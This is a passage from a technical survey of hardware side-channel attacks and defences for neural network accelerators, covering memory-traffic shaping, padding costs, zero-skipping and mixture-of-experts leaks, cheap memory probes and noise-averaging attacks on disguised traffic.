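To hide the timing, a memory system must send requests on a schedule that does not depend on the secret. Researchers first developed this idea for programs that share a processor's memory controller. In that setting, an attacker sends a steady series of requests and times the replies. When a reply is late, the victim was probably using the memory.

One solution, Fixed Service, gives each program a time slot in strict rotation. A slot goes unused if its program has no request, so if only one of eight programs is busy, it still gets just an eighth of the bandwidth. Another, Camouflage, makes the gaps between requests follow a set distribution but does not fix the order of the gaps. An attacker may therefore be able to distinguish a 200-cycle gap followed by a 400-cycle gap from the same two gaps in reverse.

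*DAGguise* (Deutsch, Yang and colleagues, 2022) fixes the order as well. It places a circuit called a shaper between the processor's cache and the memory controller. The shaper follows a public pattern that sets how long to wait after one request finishes before sending the next. It holds back any request the victim sends early, and sends a fake one if none is waiting when a request is due.

Suppose that each memory access takes 100 cycles. If a secret bit is 0, the program waits 100 cycles after each reply before its next request, and if the bit is 1, it waits 200. The shaper uses a gap of 150 cycles in both cases:

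| Secret bit | Gap in the program | What the shaper does | Gap at the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cycles | Holds each request for 50 cycles | 150 cycles |
| 1 | 200 cycles | Delays real requests and adds fake ones | 150 cycles |

The memory controller receives a request every 250 cycles either way. When another program keeps the memory busy, replies take longer, so the shaper also sends its next request later. In Deutsch and colleagues' example, the interval grows to 325 cycles. This leaves the other program more bandwidth than fixed slots would, and it reveals nothing because the delay is the same for both values of the secret.

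Deutsch and colleagues used an automated verification tool to prove that an attacker who observes the shaped traffic cannot tell one victim request pattern from another. In simulations of a two-core processor, the defence slowed the whole system by 10 per cent but performed 6 per cent better than Fixed Service. With eight cores, the advantage was 12 per cent. Eight shapers took up 0.037 square millimetres of chip area.

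The proof covers a narrower attack than the one on an accelerator's memory bus. Deutsch and colleagues exclude physical probing, so the proof does not require hiding addresses from someone who can read them directly. They also exclude what an attacker can learn from when the program finishes. According to *Revisiting Main Memory-Based Covert and Side Channel Attacks* (2024), DAGguise also requires the memory to close each row of cells after use, and it does not stop timing attacks that exploit rows left open. Some memory systems take preventive action when a program accesses one row so often that neighbouring cells could be corrupted. This action causes delays that an attacker can measure, and according to *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), neither DAGguise nor Camouflage prevents this leak in its present form.

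Deutsch and colleagues choose the pattern by running the protected program with several candidates and picking one that meets its bandwidth needs. This is safe if the program is public and only its data are secret. But if the architecture is secret, a pattern chosen to suit it could tell an observer roughly how much traffic the network needs. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to use the same pattern for all networks that an observer should not be able to tell apart.

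### Padding two networks until they match

Suppose an accelerator runs two networks. The small one moves 20 megabytes of data per image and the large one moves 120. The memory delivers 12 gigabytes a second, and for simplicity, assume that memory speed alone determines how long each network takes. Without protection, the small network takes about 1.7 milliseconds per image and the large one takes 10.

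Dummy accesses can add traffic, but nothing can remove the traffic that the large network needs. Both must therefore move 120 megabytes in 10 milliseconds. For a network that needs V megabytes, when the largest needs Vmax:

dummy traffic = Vmax − V

increase in traffic = Vmax / V

The small network sends 100 megabytes of dummy data, so its traffic is six times what it needs. The accelerator must also hold back its answer until the 10 milliseconds are up, because an early answer would identify the small network. The large network needs no dummy data or delay. If nine out of ten images go to the small network, an image needs an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 30 megabytes, and padding multiplies the total traffic by four.

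An observer who can see the boundaries between layers can tell two networks apart even when they move the same total amount of data. Suppose one network has two layers that move 10 and 2 megabytes, while another has two that move 4 and 8. Both move 12 megabytes in total. To make them match layer by layer, the accelerator has to pad the first layer to 10 megabytes and the second to 8, so each network now moves 18 megabytes, or 50 per cent more. A constant stream with no visible boundaries would avoid this extra traffic, provided that the accelerator could spread each network's real accesses evenly enough to fit it.

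Padding hides only the amount and timing of traffic, so the accelerator would also have to disguise the addresses to protect against a probe on the bus. If it used oblivious memory that multiplied traffic by ten, both networks would move 1,200 megabytes and take 100 milliseconds per image. The small network would then move sixty times its original traffic.

A designer can reduce the extra traffic by accepting a small leak. The accelerator could round each network's traffic up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 megabytes instead of padding every network to match the largest. The small network would then move 32 megabytes, 1.6 times what it needs, and the large one would move 128. Any network that needs more than 16 megabytes would move less than twice what it needs. An observer would learn which of the four sizes a network was padded to, and so could tell these two apart.

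## Is the architecture a secret worth protecting?

Making a small network's memory traffic match a large one's can increase that traffic sixfold or more. GuardNN avoids this extra traffic by treating the architecture as public. Whether that is the right choice depends on what an attacker could do with the architecture while the weights and inputs stay encrypted.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* gives three reasons to keep an architecture secret. The architecture may be valuable company property, and knowing it helps attackers design adversarial examples. When several customers share an accelerator, the architecture can also reveal what a customer uses the network for and help an attacker reconstruct private data.

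### What the architecture is worth to someone making a copy

Potluri and Koushanfar's 2024 review of attacks on neural network hardware, *SoK*, puts the cost of designing and training a convolutional network at up to $3 million and the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. Neither figure shows what an architecture alone is worth, because the first covers both design and training, and the second covers only training.

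The secret's value also depends on what it would cost to find the architecture without a side channel. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that took 40 GPU-days to find a seven-layer network, even with the number and types of layers already known. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, that search costs $1,920, which many thieves could afford. But the seven layers formed a simple chain, and Hu and colleagues argue that searching is impractical for networks with many branches and bypasses because there are too many possible designs. Secrecy therefore protects such networks much better than it protects simple chains.

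Many companies fine-tune a published, pretrained network instead of designing their own architecture. *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) argues that these companies still have reason to hide which network they chose. Its attack sends slightly altered images to a remote service and uses the pattern of wrong answers, together with response times, to recognise several well-known convolutional networks. The attack needs only an ordinary user's access, so disguising the memory traffic would not stop it.

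In the SEAL tests described earlier, the simulated attacker lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy by not having the weights. Picking the wrong architecture lowered accuracy by less, at most 12.3 points among the AlexNet candidates and under three with the decoys in ObfuNAS. The networks and images differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weights are worth more than the architecture to someone who wants an accurate copy. This is less true for a competitor with plenty of its own training data, who could train a good design from scratch.

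Learning the architecture can also be a first step towards stealing the weights. Potluri and Koushanfar note that some attacks on weights assume the attacker already knows the architecture, so hiding it makes those attacks harder. They report that methods which calculate weights only from chosen inputs and their outputs usually work only on networks with two or three layers. For a deep network, hiding the architecture therefore matters most when the attacker can also measure activity inside the chip, for example through its power use.

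### Does a stolen architecture make better adversarial examples?

An attacker without the target network's weights cannot directly calculate which small changes to an image will fool it. Attackers usually train substitute networks instead, alter an image until it fools them, and then try that image on the target. This works more often when the substitutes resemble the target.

Hu and colleagues tested how much their extracted architecture helped an attacker. They attacked ResNet-18 using 100 images from each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The attacks were targeted, meaning they succeeded only if the network gave a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. Each attack used four substitute networks together.

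| Substitute networks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Mixture of SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| Four ResNets, all deeper than the target | 43% |
| Architectures extracted from the target | 75.9% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the attack's success rate rises from 14.6–25.5 per cent, when the attacker knows nothing about the architecture, to 75.9 per cent. That is 50.4 percentage points above the best uninformed result, but 17.5 of those points come from knowing only that the target is some kind of ResNet, which an attacker may be able to learn without a memory trace. In a further test with a single pair of classes, Hu and colleagues picked sets of four substitute models at random. The sets succeeded 17 per cent of the time on average, and every set that exceeded 20 per cent included a ResNet.

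The other 32.9 points depended on the details of the layers. However, ResNet-18 is a published design, and Hu and colleagues left it out of the ResNet substitutes. An attacker who tried all the standard ResNets, including ResNet-18, might have done about as well as one with the extracted architecture. The experiment shows that a close match helps, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs a side channel to find one.

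Knowing the architecture does not guarantee a high success rate either. The attacker in the SEAL tests, who had the exact architecture but few images to train on, succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. The two experiments used different networks and images, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of knowing the architecture depends heavily on how well the attacker can train the substitutes.

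The other frequently cited result comes from *Tenet* (2021), an attack by a program that shares a multi-core processor with the victim. The program measures delays on the shared memory channel, and a pre-trained neural network uses them to predict the victim's layers. The test ran on a simulator. According to the abstract, the reconstructed architecture improved the success rate of adversarial attacks by 42.4 per cent.

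Potluri and Koushanfar instead report 42.4 per cent as the success rate itself. The difference matters. Suppose that an attack without the architecture succeeds 20 per cent of the time:

- An improvement of 42.4 percentage points would raise the rate to 62.4 per cent.
- A relative improvement of 42.4 per cent would raise it to about 28.5 per cent.
- On Potluri and Koushanfar's reading, it would be 42.4 per cent.

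The abstract supports one of the first two readings, but it does not give a starting rate or specify which substitutes the comparison used. The figure therefore cannot be used to rank *Tenet* against Hu and colleagues' attack.

Potluri and Koushanfar note that many papers on stealing architectures mention adversarial attacks as a danger, but few test it. Their only example of a test is *Tenet*, although they also review Hu and colleagues' attack. Of the work they survey, 81 per cent concerns architectures and 19 per cent weights, so the shortage of tests is not due to a lack of interest in architectures. They found no significant work on whether an attacker can use a model stolen through hardware to reconstruct its private training data, so the privacy argument for secrecy had even less experimental support than the one about adversarial examples.

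### When the architecture is already public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its architecture, because software cannot run the model without it. Sometimes the name alone reveals a good deal. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which NVIDIA used to measure the speed of its confidential computing mode, has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. A company that fine-tunes such a model has private weights in a public architecture. Encrypting the weights protects most of what the company owns, and disguising the traffic could at best hide which public model it started from.

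A developer that offers a model only through an online service, by contrast, does not have to publish the number of layers or their sizes. Ellis and colleagues used a timing attack to try to estimate such details from outside. If the design is new and gives the developer an advantage, the architecture may be worth hiding as well as the weights. The developer would then give up the practical benefit of GuardNN's approach, which lets an untrusted host plan the accelerator's work.

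Hiding the architecture achieves little if an attacker can copy the whole model. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that many models on phones have no protection. Some apps protect their models, but not while the models are running, so an attacker who controls the operating system can copy them from memory. ASGARD prevents this by running the network in an isolated virtual machine with direct access to the phone chip's accelerator. Moon and colleagues exclude attackers who tamper with the accelerator or its bus, so their design addresses theft by software but not by a physical probe.

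### What chip makers promise

Some STMicroelectronics microcontrollers, which are small processors for devices such as appliances and sensors, include an accelerator called Neural-ART. *ST Neural-ART NPU*, the company's guide to the accelerator's encryption feature, explains how to store encrypted weights in external memory. The accelerator decrypts the weights as it loads them, which adds three or four clock cycles of latency. The company says the weights are worth encrypting because they are the result of long and careful training.

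The feature does not cover feature maps or the model's structure. It also does not encrypt the instructions for the controller that takes the accelerator through the network step by step. These instructions can reveal the layers directly, so NPUFort encrypts them.

Even the weights do not always stay encrypted outside the accelerator. Some operations must run on the microcontroller's ordinary processor, which cannot decrypt weights, so the accelerator writes an unencrypted copy of the weights for those operations to a temporary area of memory. If a developer places that area outside the chip, a probe could read the weights. This contradicts the guide's statement that decrypted data never leave the accelerator. The example software also uses a default key that STMicroelectronics prints in the guide, so encryption does not protect a developer who forgets to replace it.

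NVIDIA makes a broader promise for its data-centre GPUs. In its release notes for confidential computing on the Hopper generation, it promises customers that both data and code will be fully encrypted and signed. Encrypting code matters for keeping the architecture secret because the sequence of programs a GPU runs reflects the network's layers.

This encryption protects data and code on their way to the GPU, not during the computation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an unofficial guide, explains that everything inside the GPU's protected memory region is unencrypted because the processor cores have to use it. According to the guide, the protection does not cover opening the chip and probing the memory in its package. The guide describes only the contents of traffic between the CPU and the GPU as protected, so an observer may still see when messages cross the link and how large they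 are.

Hu and colleagues planned to probe that link for part of their attack. They assumed that this probe would show when each GPU program starts and ends, and that a second probe, on the GPU's memory, would supply addresses and data volumes. With the memory inside the package, the attacker can't reach the second source and has only timings and message sizes, so the attack's success rates may not carry over.

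NVIDIA has also closed off some software side channels. Its H100 GPU has three modes, and the fully protected one disables all performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks. Developers who need the counters to find out why a program is slow can use a separate mode, which is disclosed in the GPU's attestation report. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the protected mode also blocks profiling tools such as Nsight Systems. Hu and colleagues collected their measurements with a profiling tool, so these restrictions would probably have stopped their experiment, though not an attacker with a physical probe. Disabling the counters does not turn off the power and temperature readings that *Energon* exploited, so operators have to switch those off separately.

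NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes how the companies Deepgram and Fortanix use the system to keep voice-model weights and customers' audio encrypted. These are roughly the secrets that GuardNN protects. Outsiders cannot easily check how well the system protects them. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers had to piece the design together from fragmentary public information. Only one component, a kernel module, was open source, and they relied on informed speculation for parts they could not test.

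### The falling price of a memory probe

Protecting an architecture against a probe makes sense only if attackers can afford one. The usual estimate was once about $170,000, but several teams have since built devices for server memory for far less. The Hacker News (2025) reports that equipment for the WireTap attack costs about $1,000, including the analyser that records the signals. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, says its researchers' Battering RAM attack uses a device that costs under 50 euros. Both attacks target older DDR4 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for a device that works on the newer DDR5 memory, which TEE.fail also targets.

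| Demonstration | Memory | What the device does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Interferes with memory accesses | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Makes writes disappear | $159 |

The two cheapest devices tamper with memory and do not record a trace, so their prices are a poor guide to the cost of learning an architecture. The DDRop figure also assumes a batch of ten and leaves out development and assembly labour. The $1,000 cost of WireTap and TEE.fail is the better guide for observation, and it is still 170 times less than the old estimate.

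De Meulemeester and colleagues note that earlier DDR5 probes had to slow the memory down, which makes them easier to detect. Their own device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. All four attacks targeted the protections of server CPUs, and none recovered a neural network's architecture. The attacks show that physical access to a memory bus has become cheap, but not that someone with $1,000 can already collect a complete trace from an accelerator.

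A probe on the CPU's memory can still endanger a model that runs on a GPU. Chuang and colleagues used the Intel attestation keys they had extracted to run GPU workloads without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation check, by presenting a different computer's attestation as their own. A customer who trusted the check could send a model to such a machine, and its operator could then copy the weights and the architecture even if the memory traffic were disguised.

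Intel and AMD treat physical probes as out of scope, so customers have to rely on knowing where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services are starting to check that a server is in a secure data centre, or are accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places.

These checks do not help with a camera or car the attacker owns. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who extracts a network from one such device can use the result to attack every other device running the same network. The manufacturer should therefore compare the price of a probe with the value of the whole product line, not with the price of a single device.

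## Does traffic stay independent of secrets in sparse and dynamic networks?

GuardNN claims that memory traffic does not vary with the weights or inputs, but it excludes accelerators that use dynamic pruning from this claim. Many accelerators skip zeros to save time, and many language models use different weights for different words. In both cases, the traffic or its timing can reveal the secrets that GuardNN is meant to protect.

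### How zeros change the amount of traffic

Most image classifiers replace negative values with zero after each convolution. A zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so an accelerator can skip the multiplication. It can also leave zeros out when it writes the feature map to memory. Hanson, Li and colleagues write in *Cascading Structured Pruning* that recent accelerator designs widely adopt both techniques to save time and energy.

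Suppose that a layer has eight input values, one filter of width 3 and one zero of padding at each end. The accelerator stores the output as a mask, with one bit per value to mark which are nonzero, followed by the nonzero values at one byte each:

bytes written = 8 / 8 + number of nonzero values

| Filter weights | Input | Output after removing negatives | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, −1 | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 5 0 0 0 0 0 0 5 | 3 |
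| −1, 2, −1 | 0 9 0 9 0 9 0 9 | 0 18 0 18 0 18 0 18 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 15 20 20 20 20 20 20 15 | 9 |

The architecture is the same in all three rows. Changing only the input raises the number of bytes written from 3 to 5, and changing only the weights raises it from 3 to 9. Without compression, the accelerator would write 8 bytes every time. Encrypting the output does not hide these differences in size.

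### Reading the answer from the compressed sizes

Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* how much these sizes reveal about a private image. Their attacker knows the network, has a copy of its trained weights and sees the addresses of encrypted memory accesses. The attacker runs the copy on other images, records how many nonzero values each channel contains, and trains a small model to predict the network's answer from those counts.

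In simulations, Wu and colleagues also tried hiding the exact counts by showing the attacker only how many groups of 8 or 16 values contained something other than zero:

| Network and image set | Random guess | Exact counts | Grouped counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.37% | 51.46% (groups of 8) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 64.10% | 40.63% (groups of 8) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 40.03% | 31.50% (groups of 16) |
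| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.1% | 24.36% | 19.71% (groups of 8) |

The networks used 4-byte values, so a group of 16 fills 64 bytes, the resolution of the memory bus probes described earlier. The attack still worked at that resolution. It also worked when the accelerator skipped whole channels instead of single values, with 61.63 per cent of answers correct on CIFAR-10.

The attack reveals the class of each input, which GuardNN is supposed to keep private. However, the attacker needs a copy of the weights to collect training data, and this is much harder to get when the weights are secret than when the model is published, which makes it easy. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) describes a related attack that predicts the classification from the timing of small embedded networks that exploit zeros.

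Zeros can expose the weights too. Shrivastava and Sarangi note that Hua, Zhang and Suh's 2018 attack also used dynamic pruning to determine filter weights. Suppose an attacker sets every input value except x to zero, and an output equals 6 − 2x. The output stays positive until x reaches 3, then becomes zero, which shrinks the compressed feature map. The attacker now knows that the constant is three times the size of the weight and has the opposite sign, but not the value of either.

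### HuffDuff: recovering the architecture despite compression

Compression seems to protect the architecture because the size of a stored feature map no longer matches its dimensions. Yang, Nair and Lis (2023) designed HuffDuff to test whether this makes accelerators that skip zeros safe. Their attacker chooses the network's inputs and measures the volume of off-chip memory traffic.

The attack exploits what happens at the edge of an image. The attacker sends an input that is zero everywhere except at one position, then moves that position inwards from the edge. In the middle, the filter covers the nonzero value from R different places, where R is its width. Near the edge, some of those places fall outside the feature map. For a row of eight values and a filter with only positive weights, the number of nonzero outputs is:

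| Position of the nonzero input | Filter of width 3 | Filter of width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

The count stops rising at position 2 for the narrower filter and at position 3 for the wider one. If it stops rising at position a, the filter width is 2a − 1. Real filters have negative weights and zeros, which blur the pattern, but a layer usually has many filters and the attacker sees their combined output. Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the effect on a five-layer network, where it weakened with depth.

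HuffDuff also uses the time the accelerator takes to compress each feature map. A compressor must read zeros before discarding them, so its running time can reflect the size of the uncompressed map. According to the paper's abstract, the two techniques shrank the set of possible architectures for a network on a "mobile-class" accelerator by up to 94 orders of magnitude, to fewer than 100. Networks built from the remaining candidates could match the original's accuracy with the same memory footprint.

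Shrivastava and Sarangi identify the networks as pruned versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and report 40 to 70 remaining candidates. Hua, Zhang and Suh found only 24 for uncompressed AlexNet, but 40 to 70 is still few enough to train and compare. The attack reveals the architecture but not the weights. It requires choosing the inputs, which a camera's owner can do but someone watching another user's images cannot.

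### SparseLock: packing compressed data into equal bins

SparseLock keeps the compression and hides the size of each compressed tile. The accelerator compresses and encrypts each tile, then packs the tiles into bins of 60 kilobytes. It always reads or writes a whole bin. If the next tile does not fit, the accelerator fills the rest of the bin with encrypted zeros and starts another. A securely stored table of 3.5 to 5 kilobytes records where each tile is.

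If two probe images produce feature maps that differ by a few bytes, both maps will usually fill the same number of bins. Shrivastava and Sarangi tried to run HuffDuff against their design and failed. They calculate that an attacker would face about 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ possible architectures for VGG-16 and 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ for ResNet-18.

They also compared 2,048 traces with random data. Fisher information, a measure of how much the traces reveal, was within 6.8 per cent of its value for a random source. A standard test for randomness gave an average p-value of 0.365, which means that it found no evidence of a pattern. They conclude from this that the traces are random, but the test does not establish that.

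The traffic still depends on the data, because the number of bins varies with a feature map's compressed size, and an observer can count the bins. A feature map that compresses to 100 kilobytes needs at least two bins, and one that compresses to 200 kilobytes needs at least four. Shrivastava and Sarangi tested whether the traces reveal filter sizes, but not whether the number of bins reveals something about a private image, as the compressed sizes did in Wu and colleagues' attack.

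In simulation, compression alone made the accelerator 2.5 times as fast as the baseline. SparseLock made it 1.7 times as fast, which is about 32 per cent slower than compression alone. The added circuits occupy about 0.048 square millimetres, most of it for encryption. NeuroPlug also uses compression as a disguise.

### When the arithmetic itself takes a variable time

Even if memory traffic is fixed, computation time may still vary. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit built into the cores of recent server processors. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

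They used the difference to find which of 64 hidden weights were zero. The attacker sends a random input containing zeros and nonzero values, then sends a second input with the zero and nonzero positions swapped, and times both replies. A zero weight gives a zero product either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The slower input probably has more nonzero values lined up with nonzero weights. The attacker gives a point to each position where the slower input is nonzero, then repeats the process with new inputs. The success rate was 60 per cent after five minutes and 100 per cent after 50 minutes.

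The attack reveals which weights are zero but not the values of the others, and the target was a single-layer network. In a deep network, the attacker could not directly choose the inputs to later layers. The cause is also uncertain. Dizani and colleagues suspect that the hardware skips zeros, but they could measure a significant timing difference only when the unit had been idle and was in a low-power state. A circuit that simply skipped zeros should also save time when the unit is fully powered.

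Keeping AMX awake removes the difference. This increases power consumption by 2.59 to 12.33 per cent but does not slow computation, because the unit is fastest in that state.

Many of the same researchers found a second leak in the power-saving mechanism. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) report that a multiplication takes about 50 cycles when AMX has just been used and up to 20,000 after a long pause. A program sharing the core can time its own multiplication to learn whether the victim has used the unit recently. With this method, they identified with 99.72 per cent accuracy whether an image classifier had stopped early, as some networks do when their confidence is already high. They also identified, without error, which of two differently sized parts of a language model had processed an input. Whether the classifier stops early and which part of the language model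 runs both depend on the input, so the attack reveals something about private inputs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router chooses a few parts of the model, called experts, to process each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses six of them per token. This saves a great deal of computation, but it makes the choice of weights depend on the text.

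Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *MoEcho*, using caches, performance counters and other resources that an attacker shares with the victim. When the model processes a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert received. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, which lets the attacker identify the experts used for each token.

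On DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the attack recovered private details from healthcare prompts with 99.8 per cent success. It reconstructed 92.8 per cent of reply tokens when the model ran on a CPU and 82.5 per cent when it ran on a GPU. The prompts followed templates, and success fell sharply when the wording was unfamiliar. Other users' activity also interfered with the attack. With four other copies of the model running, the accuracy of identifying experts on the GPU fell from 94.3 to 68.4 per cent.

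Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) asked how much text an attacker could recover from a complete record of the choices. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, they trained a decoder on gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. The decoder recovered 91.2 per cent of tokens in 32-token passages. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the record could contain at most

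24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token

The choices are far from evenly distributed, so Nuriyev and Kulp lower the limit to 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, so even a partial record could reveal a lot. They did not measure how well the decoder works with some layers missing, and they assumed that the attacker already had the record.

A probe on an accelerator's memory bus could reveal which experts the router chose if the accelerator fetches only the experts it needs, because each expert's weights have their own addresses. GuardNN's encryption would not hide this. None of these experiments used such a probe, but the leak follows directly from how the model works. It exposes the user's text even when the architecture and weights are public.

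The length of a reply leaks more simply, because a language model runs once for each token it generates, and an observer who can recognise the start of each run can count the tokens. Kalyanapu and colleagues also list reusing saved results from an earlier prompt as a possible leak, because the model then skips part of the computation.

### What a designer can do

A designer can restore GuardNN's assumption by processing every zero and storing every feature map at full size, but this gives up the speed gained from skipping zeros. The abstract of DPACS, an accelerator for dynamic pruning, reports that pruning made the accelerator 1.1 to 3.9 times as fast as a version without pruning.

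Padding compressed feature maps to their largest possible size saves no memory traffic compared with leaving them uncompressed. In the eight-value example, that size is 9 bytes, one more than the uncompressed size. The accelerator could still skip multiplications, but it would have to hide the time saved.

Compressing every block to the same fixed size keeps some of the benefit of compression. The designer can allow at most four nonzero values in every block of eight and always store four values and a one-byte mask, so each block takes 5 bytes instead of 8. This gives up some compression, because a block with only one nonzero value could fit into 2 bytes. *Systolic Tensor Array* (2020) uses this kind of limit with specially trained models and reports improvements of 3.14 times in chip area and 1.97 times in power at the same speed.

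The limit suits weights, because the developer knows them in advance and can train the network to respect it. Feature maps change with every input, so the accelerator would have to discard any values above the limit, which could reduce accuracy. For weights, *Sparsity-Aware Memory Interface Architecture using Stacked XORNet Compression for Accelerating Pruned-DNN Models* (Byun, Moon and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a compression scheme that lets the accelerator read pruned networks in a regular pattern. Both designs aim at efficiency, and neither has been tested as a defence against side channels.

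Yang and Liu (2026) measured the overhead of padding in *CipherGenome*, a cryptographic system that sends parts of a mixture-of-experts DNA model's work to untrusted servers. The number of tokens sent to each expert was enough to identify the source organism among 16 candidates with 54.9 per cent accuracy, against 6.25 per cent by chance. Padding every expert's share to the largest in its layer lowered this to 8.9 per cent, but the system needed 1.38 times as many token slots and ran for 1.2 times as long. Hiding the counts completely required 2.71 times as many slots. The overhead on an accelerator could be quite different, because encryption and network traffic account for much of the work in *CipherGenome*.

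This kind of padding is practical only when the model processes many tokens together. When it writes a reply one token at a time, no expert receives more than one token, so padding every expert to match means running them all. DeepSeek-V2 Lite would run 64 experts instead of six, almost 11 times the work in that part of the model, and gpt-oss-20b would do eight times the work. *SecMoE* (2026) avoids running every expert by using cryptography to select the right ones without revealing the choice to the server. Oblivious memory could hide which expert an accelerator fetches, but it can use up to ten times the bandwidth, so it might save little compared with fetching them all.

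Hiding a reply's length would require the model to keep running after the reply is complete. If every reply took as long as a 500-token reply, a 50-token reply would need ten times as many runs of the model.

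## Can an attacker average away the disguise?

Someone who owns a camera can run its neural network on the same picture thousands of times and record the memory traffic each time. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that earlier disguises cannot withstand this kind of repetition. They describe what the attacker observes as

Y = X + N

where X is a quantity that helps to reveal the architecture, such as the number of bytes a layer moves, and N is the noise that the disguise adds. Without compression, X is the same on every run because it depends only on the layer's dimensions. If N changes from run to run, the attacker can combine many readings to remove it.

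The argument holds for noise that the accelerator generates anew on every run, but not for padding. In the earlier example of two networks that both move 120 megabytes per image, 10,000 readings average 120 megabytes for either network. Repeating the measurement also does little against software disguises that a developer chooses once, before the network runs, so an attacker needs a different method for those.

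### Removing random noise

Suppose that VGG-16's first layer makes 150,528 true accesses to read its input, and that the accelerator adds a random number of dummy accesses between 0 and 44,800, all equally likely. The noise then has a mean of 22,400, and:

standard deviation of the noise = 44,800 / √12 ≈ 12,933

typical error of the average after n runs = 12,933 / √n

| Runs | Typical error of the average | Expected gap between the lowest reading and the truth |
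|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,933 | 22,400 |
| 100 | 1,293 | 443 |
| 10,000 | 129 | 4 |
| 60,000 | 53 | Less than 1 |

The average settles at 172,928, which is 22,400 too high, so the attacker has to know the mean of the noise to correct it. The attacker can instead use the lowest reading without correction, because the noise is sometimes close to zero. A designer can prevent this by keeping the noise above some minimum, but the attacker then only has to find out that minimum.

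Shrivastava and Sarangi name their second attack after Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. If the mean or minimum of the noise is part of the chip's design, an insider can leak it. The attacker may not need an insider, because they supplied the picture and so know that the first layer's input has 150,528 values. Subtracting this from the average gives the mean noise, 22,400. If the accelerator adds noise in the same way to every layer, the attacker can then correct all the others.

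DNNCloak holds back part of each feature map in an on-chip buffer of constant size, and knowing that size helps an attacker. An attacker who knows that the buffer holds 32 kilobytes, for example, also knows that the data volume they observe is at most 32 kilobytes too low.

The third attack uses side information from similar networks. Because layer sizes follow regular patterns, an approximate count is often enough. For example, one feature map in VGG-16 is 112 by 112 with 64 channels, which makes 802,816 values. If its sides were one value longer or shorter, its size would change by more than 14,000. An attacker who already knew the number of channels and corrected for the mean of the noise above could therefore identify the width after 100 runs.

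An attacker can identify some dummy traffic without averaging. Shrivastava and Sarangi applied the defence by Liu and colleagues to a small version of VGG-16's first layer, where it added 784 dummy writes to 1,568 real ones. No later layer read the dummy data, so the attacker could discard every write that had no matching read. To prevent this, the accelerator would also have to read the dummy data back, which adds more traffic.

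DNNCloak reads its dummy data back, because each sublayer reads and rewrites the output of the one before. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that the rewritten values have not changed, which is unusual in a real network and marks them as dummies. They say an attacker can spot this even when the data are encrypted, if the key stays the same. That is true of the AES-XTS encryption in current server processors, but GuardNN's counter mode would hide the unchanged values because the ciphertext changes at every write.

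### How strong is the evidence for these attacks?

Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the three attacks broke all six earlier defences in their comparison, with at most 60,000 runs. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours if real 7-nanometre chips were available. In their conclusion, they give the same time "on current machines" without that condition, but they evaluated memory traffic with two simulators, one for the accelerator and one for the DRAM.

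The time estimate is plausible because it allows about half a second per run, and GuardNN's prototype needed only about 111 milliseconds to process an image with VGG. At that speed, 60,000 runs would take less than two hours.

The claim to have broken all six is harder to assess. The paper does not report the number of runs for each defence or how close the recovered architecture had to be to the original. Two of the six, NPUFort and SEAL, encrypt data but leave the addresses unchanged, so there was little or no noise to remove.

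An experiment on Intel's SGX shows that averaging can work on real hardware. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) interrupted a protected program after almost every instruction and timed each step. The readings were noisy, partly because some interruptions came too early or too late and caught no instruction or several. Averaging over multiple traces reduced the noise, and the attack recovered architectures with 93.6 to 97.3 per cent accuracy, depending on the software library. However, this noise occurred naturally in the CPU and was not designed to mislead an attacker.

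### Disguises that stay the same on every run

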